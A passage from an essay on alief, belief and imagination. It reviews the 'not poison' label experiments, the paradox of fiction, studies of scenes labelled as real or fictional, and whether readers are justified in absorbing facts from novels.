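Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, confirmed the cyanide effect and also tested a label that denied the danger. The experimenter poured cane sugar into two empty brown bottles while the participant watched. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and showed a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". As before, participants chose which label went on which bottle. The experimenter then poured two cups of unsweetened red Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink, and added half a spoonful of sugar to each from a different bottle, using a new spoon each time.

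Participants were still reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, although less so than with the plain cyanide label. They were reluctant despite having seen where the sugar came from and having chosen the bottle themselves. Outside the laboratory, this reluctance would be sensible, since people rarely write "not poison" on a harmless bottle without a reason.

The result resembles that of Gilbert and colleagues, whose students sometimes remembered a sentence as true after learning that it was false. In both cases, people have to think of a claim to understand that it is false. But Gilbert's students had been interrupted and were answering from memory. The Kool-Aid drinkers had the word "not" in front of them when they hesitated, so forgetting the denial cannot explain their reluctance.

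### Alief and the glass walkway

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) used these experiments to argue for a separate kind of mental state. Her opening example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A newspaper reporter saw one visitor clutch the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent centre. Gendler argues that the visitors who step out must believe the glass will hold, because nobody who seriously doubted it would willingly take the risk.

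Gendler says that these visitors also "alieve" something. An alief is a cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and the muscles' preparation for retreat. Our own past experience, or our ancestors', has linked the three, so the sight of the drop activates them together. The readiness to retreat then competes with the visitor's intention to walk forward. A wooden porch also activates an alief, but nobody notices it because it agrees with the belief that the porch is solid.

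Aliefs need not involve fear or disgust. Gendler once left her wallet at home before a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She knew it wasn't there, but handling a bundle of notes had triggered a habitual movement.

The fudge experiment works in the same way. The participant believes the object is fudge, but its shape activates an alief whose content Gendler describes as "dog-feces, disgusting, refuse-to-eat". She gives a similar explanation for why a cinema-goer shrieks at a slime monster he knows is not real.

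### Why alief is neither belief nor imagination

Gendler first rules out several ordinary explanations. The participants are not trying to deceive anyone, and they are not deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the fudge is fudge. They are also not unsure, as someone might be who leaves an umbrella at home and hopes it won't rain, because nobody who throws a dart at a friend's picture is relieved to find the friend unhurt.

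She then argues that alief cannot be belief because the two respond differently to evidence. A visitor who learned that the glass was cracked would immediately stop believing it was safe. But learning that the glass is sound does not stop the fear. The fear may fade with repeated crossings, which build new associations.

People can imagine almost anything at will and stop when they choose, but they cannot control alief this way. A visitor cannot decide to stop being afraid, though closing their eyes may help by removing the sight that causes the fear. Gendler also thinks something is wrong when a person's aliefs conflict with their beliefs, whereas it is fine to imagine something one knows to be false.

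Gendler's main argument against imagination as the explanation comes from the "not poison" label. The participants did not believe the bottle held cyanide, and in her view they did not imagine it either, since the label prompted them to imagine the opposite. They hesitated because of the word "poison". If a person knows that "not poison" and "safe to consume" mean the same thing, imagining one is imagining the other. The two phrases may still produce quite different aliefs, because only one contains the word "poison". She therefore calls alief "hyperopaque", meaning that replacing an expression with one the person knows to be equivalent can change the alief.

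### Explaining the cases with familiar states

The philosophers Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino reject the argument from hyperopacity and deny that one kind of state explains all these cases. They think belief, desire, imagination and perception can explain most of the cases, with some help from unconscious mental representations.

The fudge shows how such an explanation might work. A participant sees something that looks like feces and is disgusted. They expect eating it to be unpleasant, and they want to avoid that. All their beliefs are true, including the one about how they would feel, and refusing the fudge is reasonable. The explanation doesn't need a state that combines the image, the feeling and the readiness to act.

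Nagel (2011) points out in *Gendler on alief* that the sight of the drop from the walkway produces the anxiety, which produces the hesitation. An explanation might therefore have to describe how these three parts affect one another instead of treating them as a single unit. Nagel thinks alief could still be useful if it has two distinctive features: it is not supposed to be accurate, and it can cause action without any desire.

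The second feature is hard to reconcile with Gendler's claim that other animals have aliefs. As Nagel points out, two animals that know about the same hidden food will behave differently if one is hungry and the other is full. Gendler could say that hunger changes the alief, but then she would need many more aliefs to explain behaviour. She could instead say that aliefs interact with desires, but that would make them less distinctive.

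Gendler can reply that the fudge explanation leaves out why a harmless shape disgusts someone who knows what it is. A natural answer is that the person associates the shape with disgust, and Gendler's critics can accept this without treating the whole cluster as a new kind of state. This part of the dispute is largely about classification, and both sides agree that the participant has no false belief about the fudge.

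### An unconscious belief or a mere association

Eric Mandelbaum disagrees with both sides and thinks people probably do believe, unconsciously, that the bottle contains poison. In *Against Alief* (2013), he presents Gendler with a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it contains a proposition, a claim that can be true or false, such as "that is cyanide", then it looks much like a belief, since beliefs can also be unconscious, stir feelings and prepare people to act. If it contains only associated ideas, Mandelbaum thinks it cannot explain the behaviour.

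Gendler describes the content of the cyanide alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks why someone with these three thoughts would avoid the bottle rather than the window or their own left foot. He argues that to connect the danger to the bottle, the person must think something like "that is dangerous cyanide". He contrasts this with an experiment in which holding warm coffee supposedly made people friendlier in general, not just towards the cup. That experiment is social priming research, so its result is doubtful, but his argument does not depend on it.

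Gendler can plausibly answer that associations can attach to particular objects. A dog that has burned its nose on a stove may avoid the stove but not the sink, and a link between the sight of the stove and pain seems enough to explain this. Similarly, the sight of the labelled bottle could make the participant hesitate when reaching for it. An alief might also have enough structure to link the danger to one bottle, but too little for the person to reason with it.

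Mandelbaum's other argument concerns reasoning. He cites a 2011 study by Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, who found that people would pay more for clothing that a celebrity they admired had worn, but that the premium was much smaller if the clothing had since been washed. Mandelbaum thinks that people unconsciously believe the clothing contains something of the celebrity, and infer that washing removes it. He concludes that the state must be propositional, because an association cannot serve as a premise in an inference.

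Fans may prefer unwashed clothing for the more ordinary reason that washing removes sweat and scent, which a fan may value without believing in a magical essence. The 1986 experiments also complicate the argument, because people were reluctant to wear a disliked person's shirt even though it had been laundered, and to drink the juice even though the cockroach was sterile. An unconscious belief that responded rationally to washing should have weakened in these cases too. It may have, but the experiments compared the laundered shirt only with other laundered shirts, so they cannot show how reluctant people would have been to wear an unwashed one.

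### Half-belief, in-between belief and divided belief

Other philosophers deny that a person always either believes something or doesn't. H. H. Price wrote of "half-beliefs", which people act on in some situations and drop in others. For example, a man who normally avoids walking under ladders will hurry under one without worrying if he is about to miss a train. Ichino (2014) similarly doubts that many educated adults really believe walking under ladders brings bad luck.

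Gendler accepts that the ladder case may work this way but thinks the walkway is different. If her train, or her child in danger, were on the other side of a glass bridge, she might cross but would still shudder. She would be certain that the bridge was safe, so her fear could not be a half-belief that she drops when the stakes rise.

Eric Schwitzgebel describes "in-between" beliefs, which a person neither clearly holds nor clearly lacks. His example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) is Juliet, a teacher who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. But her black students never look bright to her, and she is surprised when one makes an insightful comment. The bias also affects how she grades and leads discussions. Because Juliet's tendencies conflict, it may be a mistake to ask which one shows what she "really" believes.

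This description suits Juliet better than the visitor on the walkway. Juliet's bias affects her judgments about particular people, and such judgments are a large part of what believing something normally involves. The visitor says the glass is safe, steps onto it and would bet on its safety, and only the trembling suggests otherwise. Gendler says her cases also differ from Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between belief, such as gradual forgetting, because her participants are not confused or wavering about the facts.

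Andy Egan suggests that a person's beliefs may be divided into compartments, which guide behaviour in different situations. In an example from Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed and tells people he will take another route, but the next morning he sets off towards the bridge. Perhaps one compartment contains the news and another still contains the old route. This explanation is less convincing for the "not poison" label, because the participant can read the label, remember the sugar and hesitate at the same moment.

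Albahari (2014), in *Alief or belief?*, proposes that whether we should say someone believes a claim depends on the context. On such a view, it might be right to say that Juliet believes in equality when we are discussing her principles, but wrong when we are deciding who should grade the exams.

### Testing for inference and response to evidence

These accounts make different predictions about whether people reason from the state and whether evidence changes it.

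| Account | Do people reason from the state? | Does evidence change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alief | No | Not directly, though repeated experience can |
| Familiar states | Only if it is a belief or something similar | Depends on which state it is |
| Unconscious belief | Yes | Sometimes, as with other beliefs |
| In-between belief | In some situations | In some situations |
| Divided belief | Yes, within one compartment | Only if the evidence reaches that compartment |

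The cyanide experiment provides some evidence on the second question. Participants had seen for themselves that the bottle contained sugar, yet they still hesitated. Mandelbaum replies that ordinary beliefs can also resist evidence, and cites members of doomsday cults who became more committed after the world failed to end. But cult members have a great deal invested in their beliefs, while the participants had no stake in the sugar being poisonous. Mandelbaum himself finds it plausible that people revise beliefs that matter little to them. If so, an unconscious belief that the bottle held poison should have disappeared when participants saw the sugar.

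Resistance to evidence alone still doesn't show that a state isn't a belief. Many clear cases of belief respond to some kinds of evidence and not others. Marley-Payne describes a meat-eater who is unmoved by reports of cruelty but would change his mind after visiting a slaughterhouse. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, also distinguishes the claim that beliefs *do* respond to evidence from the claim that they *ought* to. If only the second claim is true, a state that resists evidence could still be a belief, though a defective one.

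A test of inference would be more informative. If participants unconsciously believe that the bottle labelled "cyanide" contains poison, and know that both bottles contain powder from the same box, they should infer that the other bottle is poisonous too. An association with the word "cyanide" would give them no reason to fear the other bottle. Researchers could compare how willing people are to drink from a bottle labelled "sugar" when the other bottle is labelled "cyanide" and when it is also labelled "sugar". More reluctance when the other label is "cyanide" would support the belief account, provided that the researchers could rule out general unease from seeing the word. The published results can't show whether this happens, because they compare the two bottles only with each other.

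Gendler also drew heavily on social priming, and treated the effect as beyond reasonable doubt. The failed replications have removed much of that support, although the case for alief can still rest on the labels, the fudge and the walkway. *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys, one of more than 2,000 Americans, on a more practical version of the problem, public resistance to drinking treated wastewater. This resistance resembles the cockroach result, but it is weaker evidence for alief because some people may really doubt that the treatment works.

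### Comparing a reluctant sip with a wrong quiz answer

A person who hesitates over a drink labelled "cyanide" may have no false belief about it. They lose almost nothing by refusing the drink, so slight unease is enough to make them refuse. Someone who believed that the cup contained cyanide would refuse it rather than sip it reluctantly, and would probably warn others.

Even if the reluctance did come from doubt, the doubt could be tiny. Suppose a drink is worth $1 to someone who values their life at $10 million. Considering only these two figures, they should refuse the drink if they think the chance of fatal poisoning is greater than one in ten million. Nobody would say that someone who thinks poisoning is that unlikely *believes* the drink is poisoned.

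A quiz answer normally requires much more than a slight suspicion. When asked to name the largest ocean, a reader who is trying to answer correctly will write "the Atlantic" only if it seems likelier than "the Pacific" or any other ocean that comes to mind. The answer is also a statement about the world, whereas someone can refuse a drink while saying that it is perfectly safe.

The quiz answer still doesn't prove belief, since an association could produce it, much as a bundle of cash made Gendler reach for her wallet. But in the college story experiments, readers also became less confident in their correct judgments after reading false claims. People who hesitate over the cyanide bottle don't show similar doubt when asked what is in it, so alief explains their hesitation better than it explains the readers' loss of confidence.

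## Feeling fear and pity for characters known not to exist

A reader who weeps over the death of Anna Karenina knows that Tolstoy invented her. Like the person who hesitates over a drink labelled "cyanide", the reader has the facts right and reacts anyway. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets it out as three claims:

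- People feel genuine emotions about fiction.
- They do not believe that fictional characters exist.
- They can feel genuine emotions only about things they believe exist.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Colin Radford raised the problem in 1975, although this wording came later. The third claim seemed natural at the time because many philosophers thought an emotion includes a belief. On that view, part of being afraid is believing that something nearby could do harm.

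### Radford's charge of incoherence

Radford concluded that our emotions about fiction make us inconsistent. The best argument for this compares them with ordinary grief. If a relative tells you that a close friend has died, you grieve, but if you then learn that it was a trick, your grief should stop. Someone who kept mourning would seem confused. Yet readers of *Anna Karenina* mourn its heroine even though they know from the first page that nobody died.

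Radford did not think this made people unusual or foolish. A tennis player who sees a shot heading for the net may jump a little, as if to lift the ball over, while knowing the jump can't help.

One objection is that people often have reasonable emotions about things they know never happened. Someone who misses a flight that later crashes may shudder at the thought of having been on it. In a similar case, Radford thought it silly for a man to weep because his friend, a mother of six, would have been miserable if she had been infertile. But the silliness may come from the weeping, since a brief pang at the same thought would not be strange.

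The comparison with the cruel trick is also imperfect. Learning about the trick changes what you think happened to your friend, but remembering that Anna is fictional doesn't change what happens to her in the story. The trick shows that grief for a real friend depends on belief, but not that every emotion does.

### Charles and the green slime

In *Fearing Fictions* (1978), Kendall Walton instead rejected the first claim. He describes Charles, who watches a horror film about a green slime. Charles's heart races and his muscles tense, but Walton argues that he is not literally afraid. Charles is playing a game of make-believe in which the film is a prop, much as children use mud to make pies. Within the game, the slime threatens him and he fears it. Walton calls his actual state "quasi-fear".

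Walton accepts that Charles's sensations are real, but points out that Charles has no inclination to flee the cinema or call the police. Walton later compared him with Frances, who has a phobia of dogs and avoids a toothless old dog even though she judges it harmless. Walton was willing to say that Frances is afraid, so the strongest version of his argument depends on what fear makes people do, not on what they believe.

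Critics object that watching a film doesn't feel like playing a game. Walton can answer that much imagining is spontaneous, so a person may do it without deciding to or noticing. Stacie Friend raised a harder objection in 2022, arguing that emotions about fiction can't be separated from ordinary ones by their bodily effects, how they feel or how they motivate people, because ordinary emotions vary in these ways too. Admiration for a living person, for example, may not move anyone to act.

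Walton could reply that fear differs from admiration because it normally includes an urge to escape. This is plausible, but the reply is much weaker for pity, because people pity victims of ancient disasters without any urge to help them, and nobody calls their pity make-believe. Walton's argument therefore works better for Charles's fear than for the pity felt by a reader of *Anna Karenina*.

### Belief, illusion and mere thoughts

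Few philosophers now claim that audiences briefly believe what they see. Katherine Thomson-Jones points out that a viewer who took a film's zombies for real would be too frightened to appreciate the special effects. Jake Quilty-Dunn defends a more limited version, in which the visual system registers a real face on the screen while the viewer knows that the character doesn't exist. This might explain why viewers flinch at a film, but it can't explain why readers cry over a novel, which shows them no faces.

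Another approach holds that the emotion is about real people, so a reader who seems to pity Anna actually pities real women who have suffered as she did. Some readers surely do think of such women, but many would say they are crying about Anna.

The most popular solutions reject the third claim. Peter Lamarque (1981) and Noël Carroll (1990) argue that a thought can cause genuine emotion even if the person doesn't believe it. The idea of a demon possessing a woman can terrify a viewer who is certain that demons don't exist. Walton objected that Charles doesn't consider the thought of the slime dangerous or try to escape from that thought. A defender can answer that the thought causes Charles's fear but isn't what he fears, just as a news report can make someone afraid of a storm but not of the report.

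Other philosophers go further and deny that emotions require any thought or judgment. If fear consists of bodily changes, or the feeling of them, it doesn't matter whether its object exists. *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (2024) cites a 1983 experiment in which most people who read a fictional account of meeting a snake had physical reactions typical of meeting a real one. This suggests that the bodily part of fear doesn't require belief. It doesn't refute Walton, who accepts that Charles's heart is racing.

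### Why imagined outcomes have to move people

Gendler and Kovakovich (2006), in *Genuine Rational Fictional Emotions*, defend emotions about fiction by looking at how people make decisions. Someone considering a job abroad might imagine living far from their family, and the sadness they feel counts against going. Gendler and Kovakovich use the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's research to argue that people need reactions like this to choose well.

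People have to feel these emotions before they believe that the outcome will happen. If someone imagines an accident on an icy road and stays home out of dread, the accident never happens. If people could fear only what they believed in, their fear would not protect them in this way. Gendler and Kovakovich conclude that people who could not respond emotionally to imagined events, including fictional ones, could not plan properly.

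This is a strong argument that the emotions are genuine, because it gives a reason to expect them even when people don't believe the events are real. The argument that they are rational is less complete, because a driver can avoid an icy road but a reader can do nothing for Anna. Radford accepted that fear of a likely future event makes sense, and he could say that the capacity to respond emotionally to imagined events is useful but that applying it to fiction is a mistake. Gendler and Kovakovich could reply that planning also requires people to imagine situations that turn out to be irrelevant, because people can't know in advance which ones will matter.

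The answer also depends on what makes an emotion correct. Friend thinks an emotion is correct only if its object exists, though an incorrect emotion need not be irrational. Fabrice Teroni thinks an emotion about a character is correct if it fits the facts of the story. Teroni's standard explains why a reader who found Anna's death funny would seem to have misunderstood the novel, whereas Friend's standard would make amusement and pity equally incorrect.

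### The same scene labelled real or fictional

If emotions required belief, a scene should lose most of its emotional force when people think it is fictional. Early experiments tested this badly. In 2009, Thalia Goldstein found no difference in sadness or anxiety between film clips described as based on fact and those described as fictional. But the clips came from well-known films such as *Kramer vs. Kramer*, so everyone knew they were watching actors. Another study that year found that a documentary about the Rwandan genocide caused more guilt than a fictional film about it, but the two films differed in other ways.

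In *The paradox of fiction*, Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016) labelled the same realistic footage as either real or fictional. They showed 29 young adults 36 silent clips, each a few seconds long, and described some as documentary or amateur footage and others as extracts from mockumentaries, fictional films made to look like documentaries. Electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. Participants then watched the clips again, without labels, and rated the intensity of their emotion from 0 to 7.

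| Type of clip | Felt intensity, labelled real and fictional | Skin response, labelled real and fictional |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5.48, 5.02 | 0.44, 0.42 |
| Positive | 4.69, 4.49 | 0.43, 0.39 |
| Neutral | 1.37, 1.41 | 0.34, 0.33 |

The fictional label reduced the felt intensity of negative clips by about 8 percent. The other differences in the table were not statistically significant. Even with the fictional label, negative clips felt far more intense than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that emotion requires belief.

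However, many participants may not have believed the label. On a scale from 0 (real) to 7 (fictional), they rated negative clips labelled as fictional only 2.15 on average, compared with 1.46 for those labelled as real. A more convincing label might have reduced the emotion further. The gap between feelings and bodily responses is also uncertain, because the researchers measured skin conductance during the first viewing and collected ratings during the second. The reduction for negative clips narrowly missed statistical significance in an additional analysis that allowed for differences between clips and between people.

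Sperduti and colleagues also asked how strongly each clip brought back a personal memory. Clips that brought one back more strongly tended to feel more intense under either label. But this relationship was not significant for negative clips, which are the closest to tragedy and horror, so it is weak evidence that people moved by those genres are really responding to their own lives or to people they know.

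Sperduti, Makowski and colleagues (2017), in *The distinctive role of executive functions in implicit emotion regulation*, again found weaker feelings under the fictional label but no difference in skin conductance. The same group then showed 33 people disturbing and neutral photographs. This time, the fictional label reduced both skin conductance and felt intensity, and it weakened a brain response associated with emotional arousal. But participants' hearts slowed more under that label, so it did not dampen every bodily reaction.

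The photograph experiment was more likely to detect a small effect on the body because each person saw 24 disturbing photographs under each label, compared with six negative clips in the 2016 study. It is therefore probably wrong to conclude from the 2016 study that the body reacts identically to fact and fiction.

People may also respond differently to a few seconds of footage than to a story. Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023), in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, showed viewers a 25-minute recording of a real police interview in which a murderer gradually confesses, telling some that it was real and others that actors had improvised it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how upset, disgusted, angry or absorbed they felt. Those who thought it was fiction identified somewhat more with the murderer (3.36 against 2.87 on a seven-point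 scale).

This result fits the view that fiction can move people as much as fact, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 86 people, the comparison could detect only fairly large differences. It could easily have missed a reduction of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is what the 2016 study found for negative clips. The researchers also excluded 37 people who suspected that the supposed fiction was real. The remaining viewers were therefore more likely to believe the label, but the exclusions partly undid the random assignment, since sceptical viewers may differ from trusting ones in other ways.

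These experiments suggest that knowing a scene is fictional reduces unpleasant emotion only slightly. They can't show whether Walton or the thought theories are right, because people would give fear and quasi-fear the same rating.

### Why viewers cry but do not call the police

In 1925, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed that art causes intense emotions that do not turn into action. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft explain this by saying that imagination runs "offline", cut off from action, much as Nichols and Stich explained quarantining. Derek Matravers thinks imagination need not be cut off. On his account, pity for a character includes a real tendency to help, but readers don't act on it because they know that nobody can affect events in a story.

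Documentaries support Matravers's view. A person who weeps at footage of a massacre from decades ago believes it happened, but doesn't call the police, because a call would achieve nothing. If the same person saw an attack on a live security camera, they would probably call at once. The difference comes from what they believe a call could do, and the same explanation works for fiction.

Emotions about fiction do affect some behaviour, as when viewers scream, cry or cover their eyes. Viewers who cover their eyes are more likely trying to stop an unpleasant experience than to escape. Readers who shut a frightening novel aren't running away from the monster either, and neither action requires believing that the monster is real.

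It is harder to establish whether viewers have an urge to flee or help that their beliefs then overrule. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* (Seppänen, Toivanen and colleagues, 2021) compared real and fictional social rejection in 39 students, nearly all of them training to be teachers. An interviewer interrupted them, belittled what they said or looked bored. The students met the same behaviour in improvisation exercises, where they knew it was an act. Both situations produced a pattern of brain activity associated with the urge to withdraw, and its strength did not differ between them.

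This suggests that knowing a situation is fictional doesn't remove the urge, as Matravers would expect. But in both cases a real person was ignoring the students, which is unpleasant even in a game. Skin conductance was higher in the fictional exercises, perhaps because improvising in front of someone is stressful. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about someone watching a film alone.

Some philosophers define an emotion as a readiness to act that takes priority over a person's other goals. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use such a definition to agree with Walton, since Charles has no urgent tendency to escape. If he had one, Radford's complaint would return, because his body would be preparing to flee something he knows isn't there. But that would be a minor failing, since the urge does him no harm if this knowledge keeps him in his seat.

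Emotions caused by invented images can also affect what people are willing to do about real problems. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* describes an experiment with 552 people in which artificial pictures of disasters increased fear, sadness and guilt. People who felt these emotions more strongly were more willing to make personal sacrifices for the climate. But support for climate action fell when people suspected that realistic images were artificial. Apparently, a picture can still frighten people after they stop treating it as a reason to act.

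### Whether quarantine has failed

The original Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imagination presents the paradox as an apparent breach of quarantine. In a broad sense it is one, because something a person only imagines has caused a real feeling. Whether tears over a novel are also imaginative contagion, an effect expected *only* from perceiving or believing, depends on the paradox's third claim, that emotion requires belief. If that claim is true, the tears are contagion. Gendler and Kovakovich argue instead that imagined events normally cause emotion, in which case the tears are expected and are not contagion.

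The second view, that these emotions are a normal part of imagination, has better support. Planning depends on emotional responses to imagined events, and people respond strongly to scenes they know are fictional. The reader who weeps for Anna has no false belief about her and does not try to save her, so quarantine still protects belief and action.

A feeling that persists after the story ends may be different. In the first of the four experiments in *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions*, 190 people looked at distressing pictures while imagining either that they were watching a film or that they were witnessing the events in person. The film group later reported less intense negative emotions about a new set of pictures, which were not part of the imagined film, and less desire to reduce those emotions. But without a group that imagined neither, the comparison can't show whether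 imagining a film calmed people or imagining real events upset them.

An after-effect like this still involves no mistake about the world. Quarantine fails more clearly when someone avoids their own cellar after watching a monster film, because their fear now affects how they treat a real place that is no more dangerous than before.

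## Whether leakage is a fault or a side effect of useful learning

Viewers who avoid their cellar after a monster film gain nothing from their fear, but a reader who trusts a novel about the layout of Paris may well gain something, because novelists usually get such details right. On the useful-learning explanation, the false facts that readers repeat are a side effect of this habit of trust. Readers who kept everything in a story separate from their beliefs about the world would not absorb its false claim about the capital of Russia, but they would not learn any of its true facts either.

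### When accepting a novel's details pays

An example with invented figures shows when the habit is worthwhile. A novel makes 100 factual claims that are new to the reader. The reader loses 1 point for rejecting a true claim, because they miss a chance to learn, and 4 points for accepting a false one, because they may later rely on it. They can also look up any claim, which always gives the right answer but loses them half a point for the time and effort.

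| True facts out of 100 | Cost of accepting all | Cost of rejecting all | Cost of looking up all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20 | 95 | 50 |
| 90 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 240 | 40 | 50 |

Let *p* be the share of facts that are true, *M* the loss from missing a truth and *F* the loss from accepting a falsehood. The average loss per fact is then (1 − *p*) × *F* from accepting and *p* × *M* from rejecting. Accepting is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), which is 80 percent here. Looking up a fact is better than accepting it only if the effort is a smaller loss than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer.

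The balance also depends on the subject. If readers would lose 50 points by believing a wrong drug dose from a thriller, they should accept such claims only if more than 98 percent of them are true. A warning can be worth believing even when it is probably false. If readers would lose 20 points by ignoring a true warning about a poisonous berry and 4 by needlessly avoiding a safe one, they should believe such warnings even if only one in five is true.

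*Negatively-biased credulity and the cultural evolution of beliefs* argues that natural selection has, for this reason, made people more inclined to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. A memory-error account, in which people simply forget where a claim came from, does not predict this difference. Researchers could test it by putting false warnings and equally plausible false reassurances in the same story, but the story experiments described so far did not compare the two. They would also have to check that readers remembered both equally well, since frightening claims may be more memorable.

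The argument that leakage is a side effect of useful learning assumes that most details in ordinary fiction are true. This seems likely for realistic novels, but the story experiments do not measure it, and their texts are much less reliable. In the college story, half of the claims that each student read were false, so the habit of believing a story's details would often mislead students there, even if it works well with published novels.

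Stories also mislead people about facts they already know, which is harder to explain as a side effect of useful learning. Someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean gains nothing by accepting a novel's claim that it is the Atlantic. The effort of checking can explain this mistake only if comparing every remark with memory is usually more work than it is worth.

### Five useful properties of memory

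Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, extend this reasoning to memory in general. They describe five properties that help people gain accurate knowledge but also lead them to believe falsehoods, such as the claim that people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep.

The bias towards belief that Gilbert and colleagues proposed saves effort because most of what people hear is true. The habit of treating ease of processing as a sign of truth contributes to the illusory truth effect, but it usually works because a fact has one true version and many false ones. People hear that the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires more often than they hear any single wrong answer, so the right answer tends to come to mind most easily. But a recent encounter can make a wrong answer come just as easily. In an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, people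 who had just read the name "Hickock" tended to give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, and they gave such wrong answers with high confidence.

People also combine facts to produce new ones. Six-year-olds who learned that dolphins live in groups called pods, and that dolphins communicate by clicking and squeaking, could work out how pods communicate. The readers who inferred false facts from two remarks in a story applied the same ability to bad information.

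Existing knowledge makes new information easier to learn. Baseball experts were better than other people at remembering invented facts about players, such as one player's taste for John Steinbeck's novels. By the same process, a misconception can interfere with learning the truth.

The last property is a tolerance for rough matches. Many people will answer the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" even though they know it was Noah's ark. This tolerance helps listeners follow ordinary speech, which is full of slips. It also best explains why stories mislead people about familiar facts, since "the Atlantic" is close enough to "the Pacific" that readers can miss the error. Even people who know a subject well make this mistake. When Cantor and Marsh asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors in questions, the students missed about a third of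 the errors in their own subject.

Showing that people have these habits is easier than showing that the habits are useful. Some of the better evidence that they are useful comes from asking people which of two cities is larger. People tend to choose the city they have heard of. American and German students each judged the other country's cities more accurately than that country's own students did. Knowing less evidently helped, because people are more likely to have heard of large cities.

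### Whether people check more when errors are common

The side-effect account predicts that people should check more carefully when errors are common, which the memory-error account does not. Without this prediction, the side-effect account could seem to explain any result, because its supporters could credit accurate answers to useful habits and dismiss errors as side effects. Street (2016) similarly argues, about lie detection, that if trusting people is an active strategy, it must change with the circumstances.

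Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh tested a similar idea in 2010 and found that people were less likely to notice the mistake in questions like the one about Moses when trick questions were rare. Forgetting a source cannot explain this, because the mistake was in the question itself. But the experiment measured how well people spot errors, and a reader could miss more errors without learning more of them.

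The evidence from stories is less favourable. If readers had adjusted their trust sensibly, the glaring errors in Houts's stories would have made them learn fewer facts, both true and false. The only clear drop was in their learning of true facts.

Checking a story for errors is worthwhile only if readers can spot them, and readers are bad at this. In an experiment by Marsh and Fazio, people pressed a key whenever they noticed a factual error in a story. When the facts were obscure, they flagged 31 percent of sentences containing errors and 26 percent of sentences containing correct facts.

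At these rates, if 90 of the 100 facts in the earlier example are true, a reader who rejected every flagged fact would avoid about three falsehoods, saving 12 points, but would also reject about 23 truths, losing 23 points. This reader would do better not to check at all, even if checking took no effort. The calculation supports accepting unfamiliar details when the reader can't look them up, but it doesn't justify errors about well-known facts, which readers could in principle correct from memory.

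Quarantine can also be partial. In 1985 Potts and Peterson had people read a passage about a bird called the takahe, labelled as fact for some and as fiction for others. Those who thought it was fiction were slower to answer questions about the bird when these were mixed with unrelated questions, but those who thought it was fact showed no such delay. The fiction readers had learned the information but apparently kept it partly tied to the story. Partial quarantine could let readers use a novel's true details while still treating them with some caution.

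### Whether readers are justified in believing a novelist

Even if absorbing details from fiction is useful on average, a reader may not be justified in believing a particular detail. Philosophers often discuss this question in terms of testimony, which means learning from what other people tell us. Friend (2006) observes in *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* that philosophers usually take for granted that readers can learn about whaling from *Moby-Dick*, and have given little attention to this kind of learning.

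The philosopher Kathleen Stock argues that novelists can inform readers much as historians do. Linda Grant, for instance, mentions in a novel that the winter of 1946–47 was particularly cold, and readers may reasonably take her word for it. Another philosopher, Konrad, suggests that authors can signal a real fact by being more precise than the story requires. Alfred Döblin, for example, gives the area of Berlin's slaughterhouse as 47.88 hectares. But this signal is unreliable, because a novelist can also invent a precise figure to make a scene convincing.

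In *Fiction as a defeater*, Stokke (2025) argues that learning from a novel is never like ordinary testimony. A defeater is something that undermines a person's justification for a belief, such as finding out that a witness was drunk. Stokke holds that a claim's appearance in a work of fiction is always a defeater. In *The Children's Book*, A. S. Byatt correctly dates the founding of the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, to 1884. Byatt relied on historical evidence and would have given a different year if the evidence had supported one. But Stokke argues that readers are not justified in believing the date unless they know something more, such as that the book is a realistic historical novel and not one like *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*.

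Such knowledge can support some claims in a novel and not others. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) discusses Hilary Mantel's novels about the Tudor court. Historical novelists normally respect the major events of a period, so readers can reasonably learn from Mantel that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason. They have much less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her, because the record is unclear about her character and novelists feel free to speculate about motives.

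Readers do not seem to draw these distinctions well. In *Believing in Stories*, Friend (2014) argues that people can learn facts from fiction but should be careful, because novels mix truth with falsehood and publishers rarely fact-check them. Friend concludes from the psychological experiments that readers are not careful enough. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency and the Aim of Belief*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2017) likewise argue that beliefs acquired from fiction do not meet the conditions for justified belief in testimony.

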